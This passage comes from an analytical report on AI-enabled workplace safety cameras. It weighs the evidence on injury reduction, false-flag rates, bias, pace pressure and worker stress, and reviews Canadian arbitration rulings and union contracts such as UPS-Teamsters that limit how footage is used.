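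Supervisors may also have under-reported injuries, since the monthly complaints from headquarters gave them a reason to keep minor ones out of the log. There is no evidence that they did, but an auditor would want to check before accepting the 77% figure.

In a second customer story, a proxy measure fell much more than the injury rate. Voxel reports that near misses involving vehicles fell by 98% in six months at two sites run by Vertical Cold Storage. After the company extended the system to all its sites, recordable injuries fell by 21% in a year. We should not expect the figures to match, because they cover different sites and periods, and forklifts cause only some warehouse injuries. But an employer who saw only the 98% would expect far too large a fall in injuries. Even the 21% figure has no comparison group, and at a company with 50 injuries a year, chance could easily produce a fall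 of that size.

The EU-OSHA case study of the Irish camera system gives no injury figures. The closest it comes is an example of a building-materials manufacturer with "improved safety measures" and less need for additional supervisors, but neither is evidence that anyone is safer.

Some governments have acted without waiting for such evidence. Hong Kong requires contractors on larger public works projects to use a package of safety technology that can include AI cameras, and Singapore requires video surveillance on larger construction sites, though it need not use AI. A fall in injuries after these rules began would not show that the cameras caused it, because changes in construction methods or regulators' other campaigns could also have reduced injuries. But both rules apply only above a certain contract value, so researchers could compare injuries on projects just above and just below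 that threshold, before and after the rule began. If the cameras prevent injuries, injuries should fall more on the projects above it.

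## Checking for blame, faster work and stress

A camera system can reduce unsafe acts and still leave workers worse off. Managers may punish people for acts they could hardly avoid, or use the data to make them work faster. Being watched all day can also be stressful, however the footage is used. Much of the evidence on these harms comes from systems that track productivity, so an employer can use it to decide what to check for, but not to estimate how likely each harm is with a safety camera.

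### From a flag to a dismissal

Suppose a camera flags a warehouse worker for lifting a heavy box alone. The software adds the event to the worker's record, perhaps with points for severity, and a dashboard compares the total with a threshold or with colleagues' totals. A high total prompts a talk with a supervisor, then a written warning, then a final one. The manager who decides whether to dismiss the worker may see twelve events over three months without knowing the circumstances of any of them.

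Tung, Sonn and colleagues (2025), in *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers*, describe how such software lets employers flag infractions that a human manager would probably have missed, and automatically add up minor ones for discipline. A database keeps a record of one awkward lift, which a supervisor who noticed it would probably forget by the end of the week.

The best-documented example of this sequence comes from Amazon's warehouses, in the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024). Senator Bernie Sanders's majority staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation that drew on 135 interviews, more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers, and 285 documents from Amazon. The report describes tracking mainly by scanners and workstation software, not safety cameras.

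In December 2023, Amazon's software logged 48 minutes of idle time for one worker between 7:30 and 12:10. He told his manager that he had needed the restroom several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, and gave him a first written warning for the other 34. A first warning can lead to a final one and then to dismissal. In two other cases, managers took more than ten days to tell the workers about the consequences, when few people could remember what they had been doing. Some workers now time themselves or carry a notebook to defend themselves.

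The log in the restroom case may have been accurate. The dispute was about which reasons the manager would accept, so better sensors would not have helped the worker.

Amazon's records also suggest that safety warnings can replace other kinds of discipline. When the company paused warnings for slow work and mistakes at the start of the pandemic, an internal team noticed that managers then issued more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety. The pandemic also brought new safety rules, which may explain the increase. But cameras would give a manager who wants to get rid of someone many more violations to choose from. An employer can check for this by comparing safety warnings with other warnings each month, and by checking whether the people who get safety warnings have recently complained, been injured or missed a target.

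Footage can make unfair blame more convincing. Amazon workers told the Senate HELP Committee that they skipped ladders, or lifted heavy items without help, because the proper method was too slow for the required pace. A video of them, like one of the laundry workers who cleared jams by hand, would show the broken rule but not the pressure behind it. A manager needs to know the day's staffing, workload and deadlines before deciding anything. Watching other people do the same task also helps, because if 40 out of 50 workers lift the box alone, disciplining the one the camera caught will not make the job safer.

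### Why most flags could be wrong

Software can also flag people who did nothing unsafe. Suppose workers at a warehouse make 10,000 lifts a day, of which 1% are unsafe. The system detects 90% of the unsafe lifts and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe lifts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe lifts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All lifts | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

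The share of flags that are right is:

90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

About 85% of the flags are therefore false. Safe lifts far outnumber unsafe ones, so even a small error rate produces many false flags. If 50 workers share the lifts equally, each gets about 12 flags a day, ten of them false.

The vendor could truthfully advertise this system as 95% accurate, since it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 lifts correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. Buyers should ask what share of flags are correct at a site like theirs. In this example, detecting every unsafe lift would raise that share to only 17%, while cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

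Human review can remove many of the errors, but at 20 seconds a clip, checking 585 flags a day would take more than three hours. A reviewer in a hurry may start to accept whatever the software suggests, particularly if only rejecting a flag requires an explanation.

Vendors publish few figures on how often their flags are wrong in ordinary use. In *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021), the news site Motherboard reported that cameras flagged delivery drivers for looking at a side mirror, or for following too closely when another car cut in front of them. Drivers said the flags could cost them bonuses. These accounts show the kinds of error but not how often they occur, and the software has probably improved since.

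Errors are more harmful when they fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose the camera wrongly flags 5% of safe lifts by most workers but 8% by tall workers, because it misjudges the angle of their backs. If every worker does 200 lifts a day and 1% are unsafe, a tall worker gets about 16 false flags a day and the others get about ten each. More data won't correct this and will only make the employer more confident that tall workers lift badly.

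Software that analyses faces is known to vary in accuracy by race and sex. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In IEU Victoria Tasmania's *Workplace surveillance*, a campaigner describes a worker who received a settlement from Uber Eats after arguing that racially biased face checks had locked him out of the app. A settlement doesn't prove that the software was biased, and checking identity is a different task from detecting an unsafe act. But fatigue cameras also analyse faces, so an employer should compare how often monitoring wrongly flags different groups of workers, including people who wear glasses or head coverings and people whose disability affects how they move.

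### How safety data can speed up work

A camera that checks how someone lifts a box can also record how long the lift takes. Nissan's "golden cycle" covers both movement and time. An employer with such a system can set speed targets without buying anything more.

Safety improvements can also lead to faster work less directly. Suppose better shelving reduces injuries per 1,000 lifts by 20%, and the employer then raises the number of lifts per hour by 25%:

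0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00

Workers now have as many injuries per hour as before, and the employer has taken the whole benefit as extra output. This can also happen with engineering controls. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, cites research linking robots to lower injury rates, but warns that automation can speed up the work people still do.

Amazon offers the most detailed evidence because it studied pace and injuries with its own data. Its software counts the items each worker handles per hour and the seconds between scans. One worker told the Senate HELP Committee that he had to average 13 seconds or less, including the time he spent stretching or dealing with a faulty machine. (The French data protection regulator has penalised Amazon over the way it tracked warehouse workers.)

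Amazon compares workers who do the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5% may face discipline, though the company says it rarely dismisses anyone this way. In 2020 the rule applied only to people working at half the expected rate or less, and the committee could not find out whether this limit remained. Without the limit, some workers could always face discipline, however fast everyone worked. If 1,000 workers all sped up by a tenth, 50 of them would still be in the slowest 5%.

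In a published reply to the committee, Amazon defends its targets by saying they reflect what the team at each site is actually achieving. This fairly answers the charge that the targets are impossible, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe over several years. If workers speed up because they fear discipline, the targets rise too.

### The fight over Project Soteria

Recorded injuries at Amazon's warehouses fell to 40% below their 2019 level early in the pandemic. An internal team, Project Soteria, tried to find out why by examining 42 possible factors, using 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees. It concluded that the pause in speed-related discipline had helped. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slow work. The team also found that more time off was associated with fewer reported injuries.

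Project Soteria recommended continuing the pause while it studied the matter further, and testing more flexible time off. Senior leaders refused, and asked for ways to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". Although the project had set out to reduce injuries, the team's August 2020 report then estimated how fast people could work without raising the injury rate. For workers picking items in robotic warehouses, it suggested 341 items an hour instead of 282, an increase of 21%. This would have required several other changes, including full staffing and an increase of more than 600% in unpaid time off. The Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

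Project Soteria's findings are weaker than the committee suggests. The pandemic changed many things at once. A worker with a sore shoulder may slow down, get a warning and only later report the injury, in which case the warning came before the report but did not cause the injury. People with more time off may also have recovered at home without telling anyone they were hurt.

A second Amazon team, Core AI, re-examined the data and concluded the opposite, that faster workers had fewer injuries. It suggested that slower workers might have greater "frailty", meaning that they were inherently more likely to be injured. But Core AI could not follow individuals over time, so it could not distinguish workers slowed by an existing injury from those injured while working slowly. It also had no data on the speeds that Amazon expected. Neither analysis establishes how much pace contributes to injuries,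 but Amazon relied on the second in deciding not to go ahead with a trial of slower robots.

A small pilot at one Washington warehouse in 2021 is more useful to other employers. When pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on a different job, muscle and joint injuries fell by 50%. Output first dropped from 300 to 260 items an hour, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start. The pilot lasted only about three months, so the fall in injuries may be partly due to chance. Amazon has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation, but the committee found no evidence that this came from the pilot.

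Amazon calls Project Soteria flawed and the committee's report selective and outdated. The company says that between 2019 and 2023 its recordable injury rate in the United States fell by 28% and its lost-time injury rate by 75%, while its deliveries got faster. It argues that injuries would have risen if speed caused them. But Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers and removing steps, not to people working harder. If so, the trend is poor evidence about what happens when people work faster.

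Amazon has a stronger point in a case from Washington state. After six weeks of testimony, a judge ruled that the state regulator had not established that the pace of work was hazardous and cancelled the citations. The decision was upheld on appeal. This seriously weakens the claim that Amazon's pace injures people, although a regulator's failure to prove a hazard does not prove that the work is safe.

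The committee and Amazon also disagree about whether Amazon's warehouses are unusually dangerous. The committee calculated that they recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon prefers to compare its large warehouses with other employers of more than 1,000 people. Neither comparison isolates the effect of tracking or discipline, so an employer considering cameras can learn more from the internal studies.

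The dispute has continued in New York. In October, the Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026) announced a letter to the state from labour and community groups. *After Injuries, Amazon Union Members Win a State Investigation into Their Warehouse* (Covert, 2026) reports that the department opened an investigation in early November into Amazon's practices at JFK8, a Staten Island warehouse with 6,000 workers. The open investigation is not a finding against the company. The Open Society Foundations, which published Covert's article, support the union's campaign.

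### Amazon's vans

Amazon's delivery drivers have both a safety camera and a demanding schedule. Truthout's *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (2026), an opinion piece by a labour writer, says drivers start a shift by logging in to a phone app with facial recognition. The app lists which packages to deliver and in what order, and a windscreen-mounted Netradyne camera system monitors the drivers on the road.

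The camera doesn't reduce the number of stops on a route, so a driver who is running late may take risks that it doesn't record, as truckers apparently did after the electronic logging mandate. Similarly, before AI cameras became common, a 2015 *Harper's* investigation found that UPS drivers were speeding and leaving the bulkhead doors of their trucks open to meet monitored quotas (cited in Arria, 2026, *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses’ Efforts to Spy on Their Workers*).

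An employer can check whether work has sped up by recording targets, output per hour, missed breaks and unpaid overtime before and after the cameras are installed. If output per person rises while injuries per hour stay the same, faster work has probably offset any safety gain, even if the cameras flag fewer events. Before installation, workers can also ask whether the safety system stores the time each task takes and, if so, why.

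### When safety data gets used for something else

Speed targets are only one form of function creep. A clip saved to plan a new walkway may later be used in a disciplinary hearing, a compensation dispute or a promotion decision. Each use may seem reasonable to the manager who wants the clip, but workers accepted the camera on the understanding that its footage would be used more narrowly.

Rosenblum (2026), in *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions*, uses internal documents obtained by a Canadian labour board to argue that Amazon tracks its workers closely and uses AI to stop unions forming. If workers suspect that a safety camera records who talks to a union representative, they may avoid those conversations even if nobody looks at the footage.

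Data can also leave the company. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes researchers who logged 121 instances of nine workplace monitoring platforms sending workers' data to outside companies, including Meta. This is a reason to check where a camera vendor sends data, but it isn't evidence against any particular vendor, because camera systems may handle data differently from platforms that monitor computers.

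Access logs are a good way to detect function creep. They should record who opened each clip, when, and why. If human resources staff open more clips than safety staff, the system has become a disciplinary tool, regardless of the policy. An employer without access logs can't credibly promise that it uses the footage only for safety.

### Small average effects on stress

Two reviews have combined the research on electronic performance monitoring, which includes cameras, call recording and software that tracks computer use. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) analysed 94 samples totalling more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and found that it increased stress.

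Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*, reached similar results. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules | 0.09 |

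These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means roughly that in a randomly chosen pair of workers, one monitored and one not, the monitored worker would be the more stressed about 56 times in 100, instead of 50. Critics who say that monitoring generally makes people ill go well beyond this evidence. The effect still matters, though, because the same reviews found no average gain in performance to set against it.

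The averages also combine very different systems and workplaces. A call centre that records conversations for training might cause almost no stress, while a warehouse that counts restroom minutes might cause a lot. Performing a computer task is also different from avoiding a forklift, and few of the studies examined AI safety cameras.

Interviews with workers show more clearly what the bad cases are like. Information Age's *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers* (2026) describes an October report from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. The institute's evidence included an Australian Workers Union account of a distribution centre with a productivity monitoring tool, where some employees reportedly had panic attacks before work. Another union described a young worker who quit without another job to go to after her employer made her stay on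 a video call throughout her working hours.

The UC Berkeley Labor Center and a coalition of research and labour organisations published *Bossware Comes to California* the same month. It draws on the experiences of 25 workers in fields such as healthcare, warehousing and cleaning. According to Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, some had lost their jobs and had no way to contest it because it was unclear whom they could speak to. Both reports argue for new laws and rely on people with complaints. They are good evidence that these harms happen, but poor evidence of how common they are.

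Sum, Shi and Fox (2025), in *It's Always a Losing Game*, interviewed ten workers and managers and analysed 200 Reddit posts from 2019 to 2022. People described stress, a greater risk of discipline, and managers who became more suspicious the more they monitored. Some workers responded by deliberately working slowly, tricking the software or quitting. The sample probably overrepresents unhappy workers, because 70 of the posts came from the r/antiwork forum and the researchers left out posts with few comments.

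Their paper also cites a study of London bus drivers who changed how they drove to avoid being flagged or to beat their earlier scores. Some of them may have become safer, but thinking about a score takes attention away from the road.

An employer can measure stress and trust with a short anonymous survey, before installation and several months after, at the monitored site and at a similar one without cameras. It should also track sick leave and staff turnover, both of which excessive surveillance can increase, according to OHS Reps' *Findings from the Inquiry into Workplace Surveillance*. It should watch reports of hazards and near misses especially closely, because if workers stop volunteering them after the cameras go in, the employer loses information that cameras cannot replace.

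### When footage and alerts help workers

Some workers have good reason to want a camera. Suppose a car swerves in front of a lorry and brakes, and the lorry hits it from behind. Without footage, the police and the insurer may assume that the lorry driver was following too closely. A few seconds of footage from a road-facing camera can show what happened, and may save the driver's job. A driver-facing camera can also show that the driver was awake, wearing a seat belt and not holding a phone.

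Footage can clear a driver only if the driver can get hold of it. An employer that controls the clips can produce the ones that help the company and let the others expire. The benefit also comes mainly from the road-facing camera, so it is a weak argument for filming the driver all day. Many drivers seem unpersuaded. In a survey for a 2023 report by ATRI, the trucking research organisation, about 650 drivers who had driver-facing cameras gave the cameras an average approval rating of 2.24 out of 10.

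Workers are more receptive to monitoring when its purpose is clearly safety. In *Employee acceptance of wearable technology in the workplace*, Jacobs, Hettinger and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,273 employed adults about different uses of wearable sensors and found that safety uses had the highest acceptance. People were also more willing to use the devices if they thought their organisation took safety seriously. Those with good past experiences of wearables tended to have had a say in choosing the device and clear information about the data. The survey mostly measured what people said they would accept, and that may change after a year of false alarms.

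Control over monitoring also seems to matter. In an experiment by Stanton and Barnes-Farrell (1996), people doing computer work in a simulated office felt more in control and performed better if they could delay or prevent the monitoring. Ravid and colleagues also found that workers had more positive attitudes towards monitoring that was open and less invasive. But the researchers found higher stress whatever the characteristics of the monitoring, so a well-designed system may be easier to accept without being much less stressful.

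A private alert gives the worker most of this control, because it leaves no record to worry about afterwards. False alarms are annoying but can't lead to a warning letter, provided the system doesn't store them. But private alerts may reduce risky behaviour less than coaching does, as the NIOSH trial suggested. Today's alerts may work better than that trial's warning lights, so an employer could start with private alerts and add named records only if the alerts aren't enough. Where coaching is needed, unions can negotiate limits on using the clips for discipline.

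## Agreeing terms with workers and unions

Many of the best-documented disputes over safety cameras come from Canada and concern vehicles. A Canadian union that objects to a camera can file a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the collective agreement or the law. If the two sides can't settle it, an arbitrator decides. The arbitrator usually asks whether the camera is a reasonable response to a real safety problem, given how much it intrudes on workers' privacy. The answer depends heavily on the facts. A challenge to Samsara's cameras at a bus company mostly failed, while a logging contractor had to turn its cab cameras off.

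### Coach Canada's buses

Coach Canada, a bus company based in Montreal, installed Samsara's camera system across its fleet in 2023. One camera filmed the road, and the other filmed the driver from head to knees, with sound, from when the engine started until 15 minutes after it stopped. Samsara kept the footage on its servers for 90 days. When the software detected tailgating, phone use, a missing seat belt or something similar, it isolated a clip of 2 to 10 seconds. Samsara's staff checked the clip and sent confirmed events to management.

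The union objected to continuous filming, even when the bus was out of service, and to the other ways managers could use the footage. The company replied that it had a legal duty to carry passengers safely and that Quebec's transport authorities supervised it strictly.

On 28 August 2025 the arbitrator, Francine Lamy, accepted the company's main argument. She found that using AI to detect safety events was justified. According to Fasken's *AI-enabled Monitoring Systems in Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, she found that four other features violated Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms:

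- watching the cabin camera live, which the system allowed for up to ten minutes a month per bus
- storing cabin video that had nothing to do with a reported safety event, and letting designated people open it at their discretion
- showing a photo of each driver on the vehicle-location page, which the cabin camera updated every two minutes
- sharing clips of events within the company without the consent of drivers whom colleagues could identify

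Lamy decided that the company had not shown that these features were rationally linked to preventing accidents, or that they were proportionate. For example, the software already flagged dangerous driving, so the company could not explain why anyone needed to watch drivers live. Blurring faces did not make the training clips acceptable, because people who knew the driver could still recognise them. Blurring may be enough when an employer is counting pedestrians at a forklift corner, but it gives little protection to someone who is alone in the picture.

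According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Quebec court draws hard line between legal and illegal employee monitoring*, the remedy gave Coach Canada 90 days to disable the live video, the unrestricted access to recordings, the updating photos and the unauthorised sharing. The company also had to restrict event clips to employees who needed them, and to stop using them in training unless it completely hid the driver's identity or got explicit consent. Each affected driver received $100, which covered only the period after new owners bought the company in December 2024, because insolvency proceedings had released the company from earlier claims.

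It is less clear whether the company may go on recording continuously. Canadian HR Reporter lists continuous recording among the things Lamy rejected, but its account of her order mentions only unrestricted access to the recordings. Fasken describes the problem as storing unrelated footage that managers could open whenever they liked. To be safe under either reading, an employer should keep only footage of safety events.

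### Rehn's trucks

Rehn Enterprises, a tree-falling contractor in British Columbia, employs fallers, who cut down trees by hand and spend two to three paid hours a day travelling in company trucks. Around February 2023, Rehn installed Samsara cameras that filmed the road and the inside of the cab, including the passengers, whenever a truck was running. The cab camera also recorded sound. The United Steelworkers filed a grievance in March, and Rehn did not give the workers a written policy until September.

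Rehn said the cameras would help prevent injuries and collisions. But its policy also allowed it to use the footage for "managing employee performance", and listed eating, smoking and horseplay among the distractions Rehn was looking for. The union accepted GPS tracking, as well as road-facing cameras while the trucks were moving. It objected mainly to the pictures and sound from inside the cab.

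The arbitrator, Jacquie de Aguayo, applied a test that both sides accepted. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Rehn Enterprises Ltd. v. United Steelworkers, Local 1-1937* (2025) sets out the test. Under it, an arbitrator considers whether the safety concern is genuine, whether the cameras are directly linked to it, whether the employer uses them reasonably, whether the employer had reasonable alternatives, and anything else that matters in that workplace.

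De Aguayo agreed that logging roads were dangerous. But she found that fallers riding in a truck had a strong claim to privacy, because they were having personal conversations, as they might in a lunchroom, and were not working in the ordinary sense.

De Aguayo found that the cab camera had two main purposes. One was to let the fallers know they were being watched, in the hope that they would behave better. She called the link between this and safety "speculative and tenuous". The other was to investigate risky acts that the software flagged, such as using a phone or not wearing a seat belt. This was linked to safety, but there was no evidence that Rehn had tried anything less intrusive first. Rehn also wanted footage of road conditions to use as evidence against Western Forest Products, the company that had hired it. She rejected this as well, because it had nothing to do with managing Rehn's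 employees.

The research partly supports her on the first purpose, because the NIOSH trial couldn't show the effect of installing cameras alone. She relied partly on a lack of evidence, but she also reasoned that if constant surveillance were justified whenever it changed behaviour, workers' privacy rights "would be illusory in virtually every case". So an employer with excellent evidence that cameras work could still lose if it had not tried simpler measures, such as a seat-belt alarm.

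HR Insider's *Watching Out For Privacy* describes several other faults in Rehn's system. The system produced frequent alerts, some of them wrong. An alert that had nothing to do with safety could start an investigation, for example when the video showed someone vaping. The system kept the material from each alert indefinitely, and the policy had no procedure for a security breach. In July 2024 de Aguayo ordered Rehn to turn off the cab cameras immediately, delete the stored footage, revise the policy and pay each employee $4,000.

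Rehn challenged the award at the province's Labour Relations Board and the Court of Appeal for British Columbia. The board dismissed its application on the merits in January 2025. The court dismissed its appeal in April, but only because the court lacked jurisdiction over what was essentially a labour dispute. It did not decide whether the cameras were reasonable, so the case is not an appeal-court precedent against cab cameras.

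Each faller received 40 times as much as each Coach Canada driver, but neither figure is a good guide to what another employer would pay. The provinces have different laws, insolvency shortened the period for which Coach Canada was liable, and Rehn had recorded people's private conversations. Still, a company that owed 50 workers $4,000 each would have to pay $200,000.

### Innocon's concrete trucks and Hydro One's fleet

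Innocon, which delivers concrete in Ontario, won a similar case in February 2019. It had installed DriveCam, the system Hickman and colleagues studied, with a camera inside the cab. The dispute began when the union challenged Innocon's decision to discipline a driver caught on video.

Ontario's transport ministry rates commercial vehicle operators, and collisions and other incidents were damaging Innocon's rating. The union argued that the cameras invaded drivers' privacy and were a dangerous distraction.

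The arbitrator, Laura Trachuk, decided that the benefit outweighed the intrusion. HRD's *Not everyone wants the latest tech?* explains that only a small amount of footage was viewed after an event, and the employer received even less. The article, which comes from a law firm that represents employers, emphasises that Trachuk also considered the threat to the company's survival and therefore to the drivers' jobs. OHS Insider's *Trucking firm can install in-vehicle cameras to ensure safe driving* adds that nobody watched the drivers in real time and the system saved footage only when an incident occurred.

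Innocon could point to actual collisions, whereas Rehn relied mostly on the general dangers of the road. Innocon also filmed people driving for a living, while Rehn filmed passengers on their way to work. An employer that hopes to rely on Innocon's victory needs to resemble it in both respects.

Trachuk thought the system would probably make driving safer. That is a sensible judgement, but an arbitrator can make it without the kind of evidence a researcher would want. The trial by Hickman and colleagues recorded only seven collisions. An employer that wins a grievance may use the cameras, but still has to find out whether they prevent crashes.

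The next important ruling in Ontario may come from a dispute at Hydro One, an electricity company that has piloted fleet cameras and now wants them in all its vehicles. The Power Workers' Union has several concerns, especially about cameras that face the driver. In a March award, *Hydro One Inc. and Power Workers' Union*, Stout (2026) concluded that the two sides would not be able to resolve their differences over driver-facing cameras by themselves. He scheduled mediation for 17 April and, if that failed, arbitration for 8 May. He did not rule on whether Hydro One could use the cameras, and no ruling on that appears to be public as of early December.

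### What the UPS contract allows

UPS and the Teamsters dealt with the problem in a national contract. UPS had tested Lytx's DriveCam at four centres in Texas and Oklahoma. According to FreightWaves' *UPS testing of telematics tools draws ire of union dissident group*, the company said an in-cab sensor would monitor driving habits and sound an alert so the driver could take "corrective action".

The Teamsters (2023) told members in a summary of the 2023 contract that the union had stopped the installation of driver-facing cameras. The actual rules, in Article 6, Section 6 of the Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023), are more complicated. The contract runs until July 2028.

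UPS vehicles "may not be equipped with inward-facing cameras", and UPS may not record sound or video in the cab. It must also disable the recording and monitoring functions of any "driver-facing cameras", and give the union evidence of this on request. That requirement makes sense only if some vehicles have a device that could film the driver.

The contract allows "driver-facing sensors" for two purposes. They can sound an alert in the cab about distracted driving. Managers can also use them to identify when to coach someone about distraction, but only during Integrad, UPS's training programme for drivers, or the 30-day qualification period. UPS may not use the sensors at any stage of a disciplinary process, or as the sole reason for disqualifying a driver during those 30 days.

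So an experienced driver can still hear the alerts, but managers are not allowed to use them to coach that driver. In its summary, the union leaves this out and tells members that UPS will use the sensors only to train new drivers.

UPS may not use forward-facing cameras for discipline either. The rule for GPS and telematics, which transmits data about a vehicle's location and movement, is weaker. UPS cannot discipline an employee based "solely" on this data unless the employee has been dishonest, meaning they intended to defraud the company. Misremembering what the technology recorded does not by itself count as dishonesty. This protects a driver who mistakenly tells a manager that a stop lasted 10 minutes when the GPS shows 14.

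The word "solely" allows managers to use the data alongside other evidence. If the GPS shows an unexplained stop every afternoon, a manager can go and watch the driver, then base the discipline on both the GPS record and what they saw. The contract also says that UPS cannot issue a warning notice based solely on these systems without first talking to the employee about an identical infraction. This seems to mean that UPS can issue one afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the general ban.

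UPS and the Teamsters gave up coaching, which had better evidence behind it in the NIOSH trial than warning lights did. Most UPS drivers now get alerts alone. This could still be a good agreement, since drivers may tolerate alerts better if no manager sees them. But UPS should not expect the results that other companies got from coaching.

### Whether UPS keeps to it

Some drivers argue that the sensor is a banned camera, and the World Socialist Web Site's *UPS using AI surveillance cameras from Lytx to monitor drivers* (2025) sets out their case. The outlet is hostile to both UPS and the Teamsters' leaders, but others can check the documents it describes. Wayne Adkins, a Teamster who filed a grievance, took several Lytx devices apart and found that the inward- and outward-facing sensors were both of a type common in smartphones and webcams. In its patents, Lytx calls the inward-facing part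 a camera.

UPS told a Teamsters local in a letter that it had disabled audio and inward-facing video recording. The letter said that from September 2023 the sensor would send alerts only to the driver, and that data about those alerts would not be available in Lytx's online portal.

Adkins has a good point about the hardware, since software cannot recognise a phone in someone's hand without taking some kind of image. But the contract expressly allows a driver-facing sensor that detects distraction, so an arbitrator could reasonably conclude that both sides had agreed to a device that analyses images without recording them. The negotiators could have avoided much of this argument by writing down whether the device may capture, analyse, store and transmit images, rather than relying on the difference between a camera and a sensor.

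The other complaint, reported in Teamsters for a Democratic Union's *Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors*, is that managers in some areas have called experienced drivers into the office because of the alerts. The group, which often opposes the union's leadership, calls this a clear violation of the contract and tells members to file grievances. It also says Lytx has confirmed that the devices in the delivery vans do not record audio or video.

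These reports seem to conflict with UPS's letter, because managers should not know that an alert has sounded if the alert data never reaches the portal. Perhaps someone left the data switched on in some buildings, or the drivers misunderstood why their managers wanted to see them. Checking the portal's settings and access logs should reveal which. The group does not say how many cases there were, so their frequency is unknown.

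### Cameras in train cabs

Railways have had this argument for longer. In 2008 a Metrolink commuter train and a Union Pacific freight train collided at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people, including the Metrolink engineer, and injuring more than 100. In 2010 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, recommended cameras in locomotives. Transport Topics' *Camera Rule Slammed Because It Doesn't Include Freight Rail* reports that the board believed cameras would have helped in dozens of other crashes, particularly where the crew had died or could not remember key details.

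This is a strong argument for having a recording after a crash. According to METRO Magazine, the board wanted sound and video recorders facing into and out of the cab, with at least 12 hours of continuous recording. It also wanted railways to be able to use the recordings for "performance monitoring programs" as well as accident investigations.

Rail unions have opposed cameras aimed at the crew. Using the recordings to investigate accidents raises quite different objections from using them to monitor performance. If a recording is only for investigating accidents, nobody needs to open it after an ordinary shift. Performance monitoring lets managers look at any shift, which raises disputes over discipline and function creep. A union could accept a sealed crash recorder while refusing performance monitoring.

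In October 2023, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the industry's regulator, issued a final rule requiring cameras on passenger trains, as Congress had mandated. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the lead locomotive of every intercity and commuter train must have cameras facing inwards and outwards, which record whenever it is moving. The rule does not require audio, and it does not require cameras on freight trains.

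In the NTSB's *FRA's Final Rule on Locomotive Recording Devices Is Inadequate* (2023), Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the board, criticised both omissions. The FRA thought the cost of cameras on freight trains could outweigh the safety benefits, and said it had no plans to require them. It told FreightWaves that freight railways had already installed them voluntarily on a wide scale. For crews who already have cameras, what the employer may do with the footage matters more than whether the government should require cameras.

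### Purpose, recording and access

Any agreement should start by stating what the cameras are for, because a loose description can undo the other protections. Autoliv Canada had agreed with Unifor that its plant cameras would not monitor productivity or performance, but the company could review recordings regarding "safety events, theft, property damage, and misconduct". A lift-truck driver there reported two of his own mishaps, a spilled barrel and a collision with a mirror. Managers watched the recording of that day, concluded that he had taken overly long breaks, and dismissed him.

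The union argued the managers should have looked only at the two incidents. In a preliminary ruling in *Autoliv Canada Inc. and Unifor Local 1941*, Crljenica (2026) allowed the company to use the video because nothing in the agreement limited a review to the event that prompted it. He had not yet decided whether the dismissal was justified. In an older case he discusses, the agreement said cameras were for security only, and the arbitrator excluded video that the employer wanted to use for something else.

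These cameras did not use AI, but the same lesson applies to cameras that do. A negotiator should list the hazards the cameras are meant to address, because "misconduct" is too broad a purpose. The agreement should limit each review to the minutes around the event and state what happens if a manager notices something unrelated. The Autoliv case may also harm safety, since drivers who hear about it have a reason not to report the next spilled barrel.

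The parties then need to decide when the cameras record. Coach Canada's cameras kept recording for 15 minutes after the engine stopped, and Rehn's cameras filmed people travelling to work. If the camera saves footage only when an event triggers it, the agreement should state how many seconds before and after the trigger are kept. It should also require the cab camera to be off during breaks and whenever the vehicle is parked.

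An agreement should cover audio in its own clause, and an employer that wants to record sound should have to explain what it would learn from it. The NTSB has a reason to want audio, because a crew's conversation can help explain a crash, but a vendor's software does not need sound to detect a missing seat belt. UPS and the Teamsters banned audio recording in the cab. Teamsters for a Democratic Union describes similar terms in DHL's tentative national agreement for 2022 to 2026, which covered 3,500 Teamsters. DHL could install outward-facing cameras but had to disable audio recording and driver-facing cameras for the length of the agreement.

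Coach Canada's case shows why access needs limits even when the recording is lawful. The agreement can specify which jobs allow someone to open a clip, and require that person to record a reason each time. It should also cover the vendor, since Samsara's staff looked at the clips before Coach Canada's managers did. Live viewing is harder to justify, but if an employer thinks it needs this for emergencies such as a hijacking, the agreement can define what counts as an emergency and require the employer to tell the driver and the union afterwards.

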